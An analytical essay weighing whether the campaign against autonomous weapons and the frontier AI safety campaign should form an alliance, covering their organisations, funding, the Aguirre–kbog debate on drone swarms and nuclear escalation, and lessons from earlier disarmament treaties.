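# Autonomous Weapons and Frontier AI Safety: Should the Two Campaigns Be Allies?

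## The two campaigns and the forms an alliance could take

Two groups of campaigners are asking governments to keep people in control of machines. One wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The other wants limits on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) because it fears that people could lose control of such systems. A few scientists and at least one well-funded institute work for both causes, but most of the organisations developed separately. Whether an alliance would help them depends a good deal on its form, which could range from praising each other's demands to seeking a single treaty.

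### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human input. The definition in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* is almost the same. Some weapons that meet this definition have existed for years, though they operate within narrow limits of place, duration and task.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses chess to explain what makes a weapon autonomous. Programmers write and start a chess program, but the program picks its own moves, and the game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon picks targets in the same sense, based on what its camera shows after launch. It need not be conscious or malicious. A drone steered by a distant pilot doesn't meet the definition because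 the pilot chooses what to hit.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Today that means the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the software agents that run on them. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Campaigners worry most about superintelligence, which is AI that would outdo people at nearly all intellectual work.

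By definition, at least, either danger can exist without the other. A drone that finds and attacks tanks may run on modest software, and if it hits its intended target, the commander who launched it has not lost control.

### Stop Killer Robots and the disarmament tradition

The main organisation on the arms side is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013, according to its *About Us* page. Most of its growth came after 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), issued under the coalition's earlier name, counts 68 member organisations in January 2017 and 100 at the end of 2018. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* counts 301 in 76 countries by the end of 2025.

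Most of these members are not technology groups. Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* lists Afghan landmine survivors, Australian Quakers, Finnish conscientious objectors and a network of women gun survivors in Manipur, India. It also lists a few scientific bodies, such as the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society.

A steering committee of twelve organisations runs the coalition. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition until 2021, sits on the committee with Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Article 36, a small British group that specialises in weapons policy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control supplies roboticists, ethicists and lawyers. Privacy International, which investigates government surveillance, also has a seat.

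Several of these groups come from humanitarian disarmament, the tradition of banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Human Rights Watch chairs the campaign that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the coalition that pressed for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It also helped to win the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such lasers were in general use. The laser ban was an obvious model, and Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) called for a similar pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

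The coalition has since changed its demand. It now wants a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists two kinds of weapons it would ban: systems that target human beings, and systems that operate without meaningful human control, the campaigners' standard for human involvement in any use of force. The instrument would restrict all other autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject since 2014, mainly in Geneva, but have not yet agreed on a treaty.

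The coalition's goals also extend beyond the battlefield to policing and border control, and it objects to "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data on which machines then act. In 2025 it widened its scope again to include AI that helps armies find targets and advises officers on whom to strike. Stop Killer Robots describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and ends with an algorithm that picks out individuals. The arms campaign has therefore moved towards civilian AI through its concern with data and surveillance, but its mission, vision and goals do not cover loss of control over frontier models.

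### The frontier safety groups

The frontier safety campaign has no coalition of that kind and no common platform. It consists of separate organisations whose demands differ in strength.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, is the oldest of the main groups. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) defines its mission as steering powerful technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", which include nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. In 2024 it worked on the European Union's AI Act. It also backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. That year it also launched the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts reviewed six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google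 DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. The panel judged that the firms openly pursuing human-level general AI lacked adequate plans for keeping it under human control.

In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under its Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *All Open Letters*, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

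The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco does research and advocacy. It is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, does research, teaching and policy work in Paris. In 2025 it helped organise an appeal for international red lines, which are specific uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit in all circumstances.

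ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI is a movement of volunteers and street protesters that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until their makers can show that the systems are safe and under democratic control.

The frontier safety campaign's demands vary widely, which matters to anyone on the arms side who is weighing an alliance. Supporting safety tests for AI companies is a modest step that many legislators have already taken, while supporting a ban on superintelligence means taking a position on the future of a whole industry. Arms campaigners therefore need to know which demand they would be endorsing. Stop Killer Robots is easier to endorse because its members have agreed on one treaty.

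### Members, money, expertise and audience

The arms coalition's strength is its membership. It pays small grants to local groups, which lobby their own parliaments and foreign ministries. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists $232,280 in such grants over two rounds, for national work in countries including Paraguay, Togo and Pakistan, and for some regional projects. On the frontier side, the Future of Life Institute works mainly through its own staff, its grants and the people who sign its letters. PauseAI has local volunteers, but the frontier side has nothing like the arms coalition's 300 organisations with a common goal.

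The AI safety campaign, however, has far more money. The coalition's income in the year to March 2021 was $1.16 million, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022). Its new Swiss association, which began operating in August 2025, took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs by the end of that year. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, according to its *Finances*. Its marketing and communications alone cost $5.8 million, about five times the coalition's whole income in 2020–21. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and other coalition members pay for much of their weapons work from their own budgets.

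The coalition and the Future of Life Institute each depend heavily on a single channel for their funds. Most of the coalition's money arrives through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, a Geneva body that passes on other people's gifts. The institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The Lightcone Foundation, on whose board the institute's executive director sits, gave $45.2 million. The institute refuses funds from governments, large technology companies and firms that are trying to build general AI, while the coalition accepts government money, including from the city and canton of Geneva.

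The two campaigns also have different expertise. The arms campaigners know the laws of war and how to get a treaty negotiated, but they have been weaker on the technology, at least in Russell's experience. He recalls that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and others in arms control were predicting autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The component technologies already existed. The frontier groups have closer ties to AI researchers but less experience of disarmament diplomacy.

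Stop Killer Robots mainly addresses diplomats and members of parliament, and more recently investors and religious leaders. The frontier groups spend more of their effort on legislators in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento, on AI companies and on the general public. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception. It has written a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats, and in April 2024 it and Stop Killer Robots both took part in intergovernmental conferences in Freetown and Vienna.

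### Who works in both

Russell became involved in the new campaign against killer robots in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support. He had studied AI for decades, had worked on verifying the nuclear test-ban treaty, and belonged to one of the organisation's local committees in California. The email warned that a robot might shoot a child playing with a toy gun, and that robots lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier. Russell was puzzled at first, but he suggested starting with a professional rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

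He went on to address the Geneva talks in 2015, where he advised diplomats on small drones, and he conceived *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the film. He also works on frontier AI safety. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, and sat on the panel for the institute's AI Safety Index, which graded companies on their plans for controlling general AI.

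Russell's case differs in part from the campaigners', however. He came to see their emphasis on accidental civilian deaths as a strategic mistake. His own argument is that cheap autonomous weapons are a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, because a few people could release a million of them without needing an operator for each. He hoped that this would appeal to the self-interest of governments that moral arguments had not persuaded.

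In late 2019 Tegmark gathered supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including Russell, at his house in Boston. They explored a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for such weapons, and so rule out only small anti-personnel ones. Russell thought this better than nothing but far from ideal, since agreeing to it would in practice mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill. The ban would also have fallen well short of what Stop Killer Robots now demands.

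The Future of Life Institute's own position is much closer to the coalition's. Its *Slaughterbots are here* calls for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target humans, behave very unpredictably or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. But the institute has no seat on the coalition's steering committee, and its page on autonomous weapons does not mention membership. It is unconfirmed whether the institute is one of the 300 or so ordinary members.

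There is also no evidence that the institute funds the coalition. Over the years, Stop Killer Robots has listed the Oak Foundation, the Network for Social Change, the Austrian foreign ministry, a private Japanese donor called United Peace International, the Geneva authorities and the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation as donors, but not the institute. Some doubt remains because much of the Swiss foundation's money came from anonymous givers, but Stop Killer Robots described them as a group of private donors based in Geneva, which does not sound like an American institute.

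The institute has used AI safety money to help develop the arms campaign's central idea, meaningful human control. In 2015 it gave Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, a grant for a project on the concept with Article 36, one of the coalition's leading members. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* traces the money to a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced the grant programme's awards to 37 AI safety teams next to an open letter against autonomous weapons.

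### Four degrees of alliance

An alliance could take any of four forms.

*Endorsement* means that one campaign publicly supports the other's demand. It requires little of either campaign, and either can withdraw it. Currently, the support comes mostly from the AI safety side. The Future of Life Institute supports a weapons treaty, while the coalition's stated goals do not include limits on frontier AI.

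A *joint appeal* is a single text, such as an open letter or a statement to a UN meeting, that both campaigns sign. The wording has to suit both, and the organisations must support it as organisations, since individual sympathisers will sign many things. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* is a borderline case. Its signatories include two coalition members, the New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, but it was the institute's pledge and covered only weapons.

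*Sharing members, staff or money* can happen without any wider agreement, as Roff's grant shows. It can also create dependence. One per cent of what the Future of Life Institute gave away in 2025 would have more than covered the coalition's small grants for 2024–25. Like an endorsement or a joint appeal, a project grant such as Roff's is compatible with limited cooperation, in which the campaigns work together on particular demands but keep their own organisations, arguments and goals.

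*Seeking one law or treaty* would be the closest form of alliance. Both campaigns would push for a single text with rules on autonomous weapons and frontier AI, so opposition to either set of rules could delay the other. Neither Stop Killer Robots' treaty demand nor the Statement on Superintelligence includes this proposal.

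## The case for an alliance

The fullest argument for joining the two causes came from the frontier side, in Anthony Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, posted it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them already feared a catastrophe from general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but Aguirre had the impression that they saw autonomous weapons as somebody else's problem.

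He offered them three arguments. Governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing general AI. Cheap anti-personnel drones could be weapons of mass destruction. And autonomous weapons of all kinds could make a war between great powers more likely.

Aguirre's main critic in the comments was a user called kbog, whose long review *On AI weapons* (2019) had concluded that such weapons were more likely to do good than harm and that campaigning against them was not worth the effort. Aguirre read the review only after finishing his own post. They agree on what would count as a disaster, so their dispute is mostly about facts and probabilities, and some of those facts have changed since 2020.

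### Practice for governing general AI

Aguirre listed several parallels between autonomous weapons and general AI. Companies or countries may rush to build general AI and neglect safety because coming second looks disastrous, and the race to build autonomous weapons is literally an arms race. Armed forces may get involved in general AI and are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons. Secrecy is likely in both fields. In both, the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence.

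A treaty on general AI would require rival military powers to restrain themselves, and Aguirre doubted that the institutions for this would appear without groundwork. Most bodies that work on AI policy leave out military uses. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to begin. When leading AI researchers voted on a set of principles at Asilomar in California, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons ranked highest. In a public survey commissioned by the coalition against the weapons, 61 per cent opposed them and 22 per cent favoured them. Aguirre also saw no strong interest group pushing for the weapons.

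kbog agreed that the world needed practice, but thought a ban would take it away. Armed forces have to test systems that can kill people to a high standard, and they do so under hostile public scrutiny, so *On AI weapons* suggested that their safety methods might spread to civilian AI. Aguirre answered that the practice he had in mind was diplomatic. Adversaries would have to agree which decisions machines may take, and then enforce the agreement. Engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems, which hardly anyone wanted to prohibit.

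Aguirre's argument is stronger than kbog's, partly because kbog assumed that nobody wanted to lay the groundwork for a ban on general AI, only for its responsible development. But in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which is on Aguirre's side, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and campaigners who want a prohibition need people who have negotiated one.

kbog also doubted that one treaty teaches much about another. The Mine Ban Treaty already outlaws a simple kind of autonomous weapon, since a landmine picks its victim without a human decision. Had anyone learned from it how to coordinate on general AI? Aguirre's reply in the same thread was that the Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison and has taught people something about governing a dangerous technology. He didn't specify what. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly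 violated it for years, so it is a poor model for a field in which cheating could be both easy and decisive. kbog's doubt mostly stands. It also limits what Stop Killer Robots can offer, because much of the coalition's expertise comes from landmines and cluster munitions.

The weakest part of the precedent argument is the claim that an agreement on autonomous weapons would be easy to reach. kbog thought this plainly false, arguing that defence companies could lobby for the weapons, governments would cite national security, and states would find it easier to agree about supercomputers or civilian AI. Aguirre replied that an agreement on something no army cares about would prove little. That is fair, but it shows that his test case is important, not that it is easy. kbog added that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle.

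That prediction has held up well. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Only part of this money pays for weapons that choose their own targets, but it is enough to create the interest groups that Aguirre could not see in 2020. States have now discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty. If these talks are the practice run, governments may learn from them that such agreements fail.

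Two further points limit the argument. One reader observed, and Aguirre agreed, that countries can know they would all gain from restraint and still race because each fears that the others will cheat. A useful precedent would therefore have to include a way to check compliance, rather than only declare shared values. In another discussion of the post, Aguirre also accepted that a weapons treaty would matter less if private firms developed general AI and governments played a secondary part. Today's most capable models are commercial products that armed forces buy and use, but a treaty between armies would not by itself restrain the companies that build them.

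### Cheap drones as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction by how few people it takes to use. Deaths from rifles, tanks and aircraft rise roughly in line with the number of people using them, but deaths from a nuclear bomb don't. A swarm of small autonomous drones would resemble the bomb in this respect, because one person could launch thousands. Russell argues the same, and the Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* repeats the definition for the general public.

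Aguirre then estimated the cost. He imagined a tiny drone with a single bullet or charge and the electronics of a smartphone, and supposed that mass production could bring its cost down to $100. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200, which he doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million, and he thought the drones might fit in a 40-foot shipping container. By his reckoning, this would be about as cheap per death as a nuclear strike, and far cheaper to develop.

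Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, checked the comparison against estimates for nuclear weapons: $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18–53 million for a North Korean warhead. Aguirre's $40 million would thus buy eight B61s, excluding the aircraft needed to drop them. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms would be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but perhaps easier to get, since making drones doesn't require uranium.

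They also asked whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. At Aguirre's prices, that would take two million drones and $400 million. They judged it unlikely in the near term, mainly because industry could not make enough lethal drones with a useful range. They relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast useless as a guide to production. According to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), attack drones had caused 302,000 Russian casualties since January. ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency with an incentive to publish a high number, but even a tenth of that number is far more than 2,000 drones could cause.

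kbog's objections were more physical. A $100 microdrone might fly only 100 metres, and drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. If they flew at 20 kilometres an hour from one container, they would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. The first explosions would set off warnings on every phone in the city, most people would already be indoors or in vehicles, and the batteries would soon run out. Defenders could use nets, guns or drones of their own. kbog also thought it telling that, three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be building the thing the film showed.

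Aguirre called most of this speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would stop improving while defenders protected every soft target, and he added that people forced to live behind nets would already have lost a great deal. He agreed that a terrorist group was unlikely to assemble hundreds of thousands of drones, and worried more about small states and the arms makers who might supply them. In response to the claim that nobody was building such weapons, he cited Turkey's Kargu drones. Evidence since then has strengthened his case. A 2021 UN report suggested that Kargu drones had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human direction, and there are early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face and fires.

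The cost per kill has also moved towards Aguirre's $400 estimate, though not as far as some of his supporters think. In *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), Matt Lerner, who runs research at the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, judges Ukraine's drones "almost there" at about $1,000 for each Russian killed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026) reports a similar figure from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch. He puts the average over the past year at $918 per soldier killed, with 337 killed a day. Reuters could not verify the data.

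The branch's other figures don't fit with 337 deaths a day. Charter 97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026) does report 50,900 Russians killed in the first five months of the year, or 337 a day. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) reports Brovdi's claim of 102,000 killed *or wounded* in twelve months, which is only 279 a day. Euromaidan Press' *Over 2,000 Russian casualties in first six days of June* (2026) gives 1,006 killed and 1,090 wounded, or 349 casualties a day, of whom 168 died. So 337 is probably the number killed or wounded each day, and $918 the cost per casualty. If 48 per cent of casualties die, as in those six days, each death costs about $1,900, nearly five times Aguirre's estimate.

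Even so, the war has shown that small drones are cheap, that armies can get them in huge numbers, and that they kill people very effectively. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers on some stretches of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. kbog's suspicion that such weapons were "not so easy or useful" now looks wrong.

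But Ukraine has not yet shown that a few people can kill large numbers. Brovdi's units make up 2.5 per cent of the armed forces and account for about a third of Russian losses, but they still need thousands of soldiers, many of them piloting drones one at a time. Lerner calls the drones slaughterbots, but by Aguirre's definition a slaughterbot has no pilot. The victims are also mostly soldiers near a front line, and the losses have built up over many months. Nobody has sent an autonomous swarm against a city, so kbog's points about range and warning remain untested.

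Forecasters expect smaller attacks. Lerner cites a 75 per cent forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035, a threshold far below 100,000 deaths. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, sets four conditions for a global catastrophe: drones must cost less than a dollar, defences must lag behind, armies must adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and general AI must arrive late. The last condition is a problem for an alliance, because a campaigner who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to fear what drones might become in twenty years.

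### War between great powers

Aguirre's argument about war concerns autonomous weapons that fight one another, and doesn't depend on swarms killing civilians. A commander wants a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behavior, so each side has a reason to make its weapons less rule-bound and harder to predict. Each side also has a reason to make them faster. If two such forces are close together in a crisis, they may react to each other in ways that neither government foresaw, before anyone can step in. Aguirre expected little chance of de-escalation, because a weapon built to hold back would be at a disadvantage.

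He also feared that governments would attack more readily if they risked no soldiers and could hope to deny responsibility, and that a new class of weapon would unsettle the balance of power. Any resulting conflict might draw in nuclear states.

To show how much this could matter, he compared two versions of the same war. In the first, human soldiers fight and N of them die. The probability that the war turns nuclear is Pn, and a nuclear war would kill M people, so expected deaths are N + PnM. In the second, machines replace all the soldiers, nobody dies in the conventional fighting, and the probability of nuclear war is Py. Expected deaths are PyM. Aguirre gave the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N), but this does not follow from his two totals. Subtracting one from the other gives

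(Py − Pn)M − N,

as a reader pointed out in the comments.

Because of this error, any increase in the risk of nuclear war, however small, makes the machines worse under the printed formula. Under the correct formula, they are worse only if the increase is large enough to outweigh the lives saved by keeping soldiers at home. Suppose that N is 20,000, M is a billion, and machines raise the probability of nuclear war by one in a million. The printed formula then gives about 1,000 extra deaths, while the correct one gives 19,000 fewer.

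The break-even point is a rise in probability of N/M. Aguirre put N at tens of thousands at most and M at one to seven billion. The larger N below allows for a much larger war.

| Soldiers saved (N) | Deaths in a nuclear war (M) | Break-even rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20,000 | 7 billion | 1 in 350,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 3,300 |
| 300,000 | 7 billion | 1 in 23,000 |

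The corrected calculation therefore still supports Aguirre's position as long as autonomous weapons raise the risk at all, because even a tiny increase would outweigh the lives saved.

kbog's own estimate of the benefit leads to much the same place. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre had cited estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades, and asked what would happen if that chance grew by a tenth. At the bottom of his ranges the expected cost is 500,000 lives, slightly less than kbog's saving. But kbog thought the middle of the ranges was nearer a 10 per cent chance and four billion deaths, which makes the cost 40 million. On those numbers, an increase one-sixtieth as large would be enough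 to wipe out the benefit. kbog came to accept that escalation to nuclear war was "much more important" than some of the direct effects.

But kbog did not accept that the risk would rise by anything like a tenth. *On AI weapons* gives several reasons. A government can accept compensation for a destroyed robot in a way it cannot for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines may be easier to settle. Machines that respond instantly make a surprise attack less tempting. A sudden firefight need not start a war, just as a sudden stock market crash seldom starts a recession. In the comments on Aguirre's post, kbog added that predictions about new military technology have often been wrong, which Aguirre took as a reason for caution.

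Neither Aguirre nor kbog had a way to measure the effect, and drone warfare since 2022 doesn't provide one, because Ukraine and Russia were already at war and most of their drones had human pilots. But they disagreed less about the direction of the effect than the exchange suggests. kbog's own review had concluded that escalation problems would probably get worse, though by less than people feared. Because the break-even point is so low, that conclusion is nearly enough to support Aguirre's argument, which is the strongest of his three.

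It is less clear that the argument about mass destruction supports the arms campaign's treaty. The coalition would ban weapons that target people, which fits the argument, but it would only regulate most machines that fight other machines. Some of the worst paths to nuclear war may not involve autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces could make nuclear use more likely, and consider this a greater danger than swarms. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) likewise places the most serious long-term risk in nuclear command and communications, where faster systems leave commanders less time to think. An army could comply with a strict treaty on drones and still use software that rushes a president's decision about nuclear weapons.

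### What the campaigns could give each other

Aguirre wrote mainly about dangers, but an organisational case for an alliance follows fairly easily from his post. The public already understands the campaign against autonomous weapons and mostly supports it. Besides the survey in which 61 per cent opposed the weapons, he cited a European poll in which 73 per cent wanted a treaty to prohibit them. The coalition commissioned that poll too, and Aguirre warned that most people know little about the subject and may change their minds. Still, a frontier group that has to explain superintelligence from scratch might welcome an issue that needs less explaining.

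The coalition could also offer its diplomatic experience and its members' contacts in foreign ministries. In return, AI researchers could give the arms campaign technical credibility. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Ryan Badman, Kanaka Rajan and others, argues that regulation should draw on such expertise. Researchers have been slow to offer it. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), academics had worried mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and rogue general AI, while the arms industry was already deploying AI-guided weapons. Some AI policy groups have taken up the issue of autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Policy, an American organisation that lobbied for AI safety laws, issued its *Report on Autonomous Weapons and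 AI Policy* in 2024.

The two campaigns may also share a concern about the use of autonomous weapons to take or keep power at home, a danger that Aguirre treated only briefly. kbog thought campaigners should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Autonomous weapons might obey a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do. Another reader suggested that helping autocracies stay in power could be among the weapons' most troubling effects. Stop Killer Robots already objects to their use in policing, and people who study extreme risks have long worried about a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

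One objection to an alliance is that campaigning on weapons could reduce the frontier groups' influence. Aguirre had heard that it would antagonise the American government and military, but he thought this concern misguided, because limits would serve American security and neither the government nor the military has a single view. kbog objected instead that public alarm about killer robots affects Western engineers most. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to help find targets, after its staff protested, and kbog feared that China and Russia would gain from such episodes. Aguirre answered that people have to condemn a weapon before governments will agree to give it up. kbog accepted that careful work towards an international agreement avoids the problem, and most of the arms coalition's work is of this kind.

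Founders Pledge shares nearly all of Aguirre's concerns but draws a different practical conclusion. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for the charity, Ruhl (2022) argued that the main dangers were great-power war and nuclear escalation, and that the largest campaigning organisations neglected them because they concentrated on humanitarian harm. Founders Pledge's summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, advises donors against focusing on a legally binding ban. It recommends research and confidence-building measures (practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other) instead, starting with the few states most likely to use the weapons.

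Lerner is more alarmed in his 2026 restatement, but he does not call for a treaty there either. He points to the American military's new Autonomous Warfare Command and to the speed at which Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza. The remedies he describes are mostly meetings, such as the unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts that Founders Pledge has paid for. He credits years of such work with laying the groundwork for Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

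## The case for separation and the case for limited cooperation

Someone can share Aguirre's fears, as Founders Pledge does, and still want the two campaigns to stay separate. Others want them to cooperate on a few demands and otherwise stay separate. No leading organisation on either side seems to have published a full case for separation. The arguments for it come from the history of disarmament, research on advocacy, and AI ethicists who have fallen out with the frontier groups.

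### What earlier bans had in common

Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, when mines were killing or maiming thousands of people every year. Governments first tried to restrict mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can hold up all the others, and in 1996 it produced only partial restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It opened talks in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008.

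The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) held up these treaties as a model in a kit for its campaigners. It credited partnerships between like-minded countries, UN agencies, the Red Cross and coalitions of non-governmental organisations. It said the treaties prevent suffering "even without the signatures of all the major military powers".

A good reason for separation is that the frontier AI campaign needs governments that disarmament campaigners have learned to do without. A landmine treaty can work without the United States, Russia and China, because every country that joins destroys its own mines and adds to the stigma against them. But a treaty on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies that build the best models.

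The earlier treaties also banned things that a soldier could recognise. An anti-personnel mine is designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it. The definition of a cluster munition is longer, but it is also based on physical facts, such as the number and weight of the small bombs. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and engage a single target. So the negotiators of one of the coalition's model treaties accepted a limited kind of automatic targeting as a safeguard for civilians.

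Autonomy is much harder to define, because software can add it to many kinds of weapon. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, blame this complexity for part of the coalition's lack of success. They collected statements by supporters of a ban and found that the statements contradicted one another. Human Rights Watch's definition covered even weapons that attack only radars or missiles, while Amnesty International's required a human target. PAX wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, but another group's website said they did. Some supporters treated AI as essential to such weapons and others did not. Russia in 2017 and China in 2018 cited the lack of working examples or of an agreed definition as reasons for going slowly.

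Allies who have this much trouble describing a weapon are unlikely to find it easier to describe a weapon and a superintelligence together. But part of the criticism is out of date, because the coalition has agreed on two kinds of weapon it wants to prohibit. Russia and China may also have had other reasons to go slowly.

Documented victims are harder to find for either campaign than they were for the campaign against landmines. Mine survivors could go to a conference and show diplomats what had happened to them. Autonomous weapons may have killed people in Libya and Ukraine, but after an explosion it is difficult to prove that no human chose the target. Campaigners against superintelligence have no survivors to send. The ban on blinding lasers shows that a campaign can succeed before there are many victims, but as Solovyeva and Hynek point out, that ban concerned one specific weapon with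 one well-defined effect, permanent blindness. People who fear superintelligence don't agree on how it would cause harm.

The disarmament model has weakened somewhat. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. The coalition must now defend its old bans while seeking a new one, so it has less time for other causes.

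### How campaigners choose their weapons

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noted in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) that campaigners had won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s but had overlooked at least as many comparable ones. She attributed much of the difference to decisions by a few highly connected organisations, rather than to states or to the activists who first raise an issue.

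Autonomous weapons fit this pattern. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, an article about her book *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter asks why Human Rights Watch and similar organisations paid these weapons so little attention between 2004 and 2012, even though people were lobbying for action. Roboticists and philosophers had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, but most humanitarian groups stayed away until Human Rights Watch took the lead, and then joined readily. Carpenter also found it odd that the campaigners chose a category of weapon that did not yet exist and that few people had heard of, when depleted uranium was said to be harming thousands of people and the public already cared about ordinary drones.

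If Carpenter is right, the decision on an alliance rests largely with Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and a handful of others. A frontier AI safety group could persuade fifty small coalition members and still change very little. The central organisations also work on many other issues and have reputations to protect, so they have reason to avoid anything speculative.

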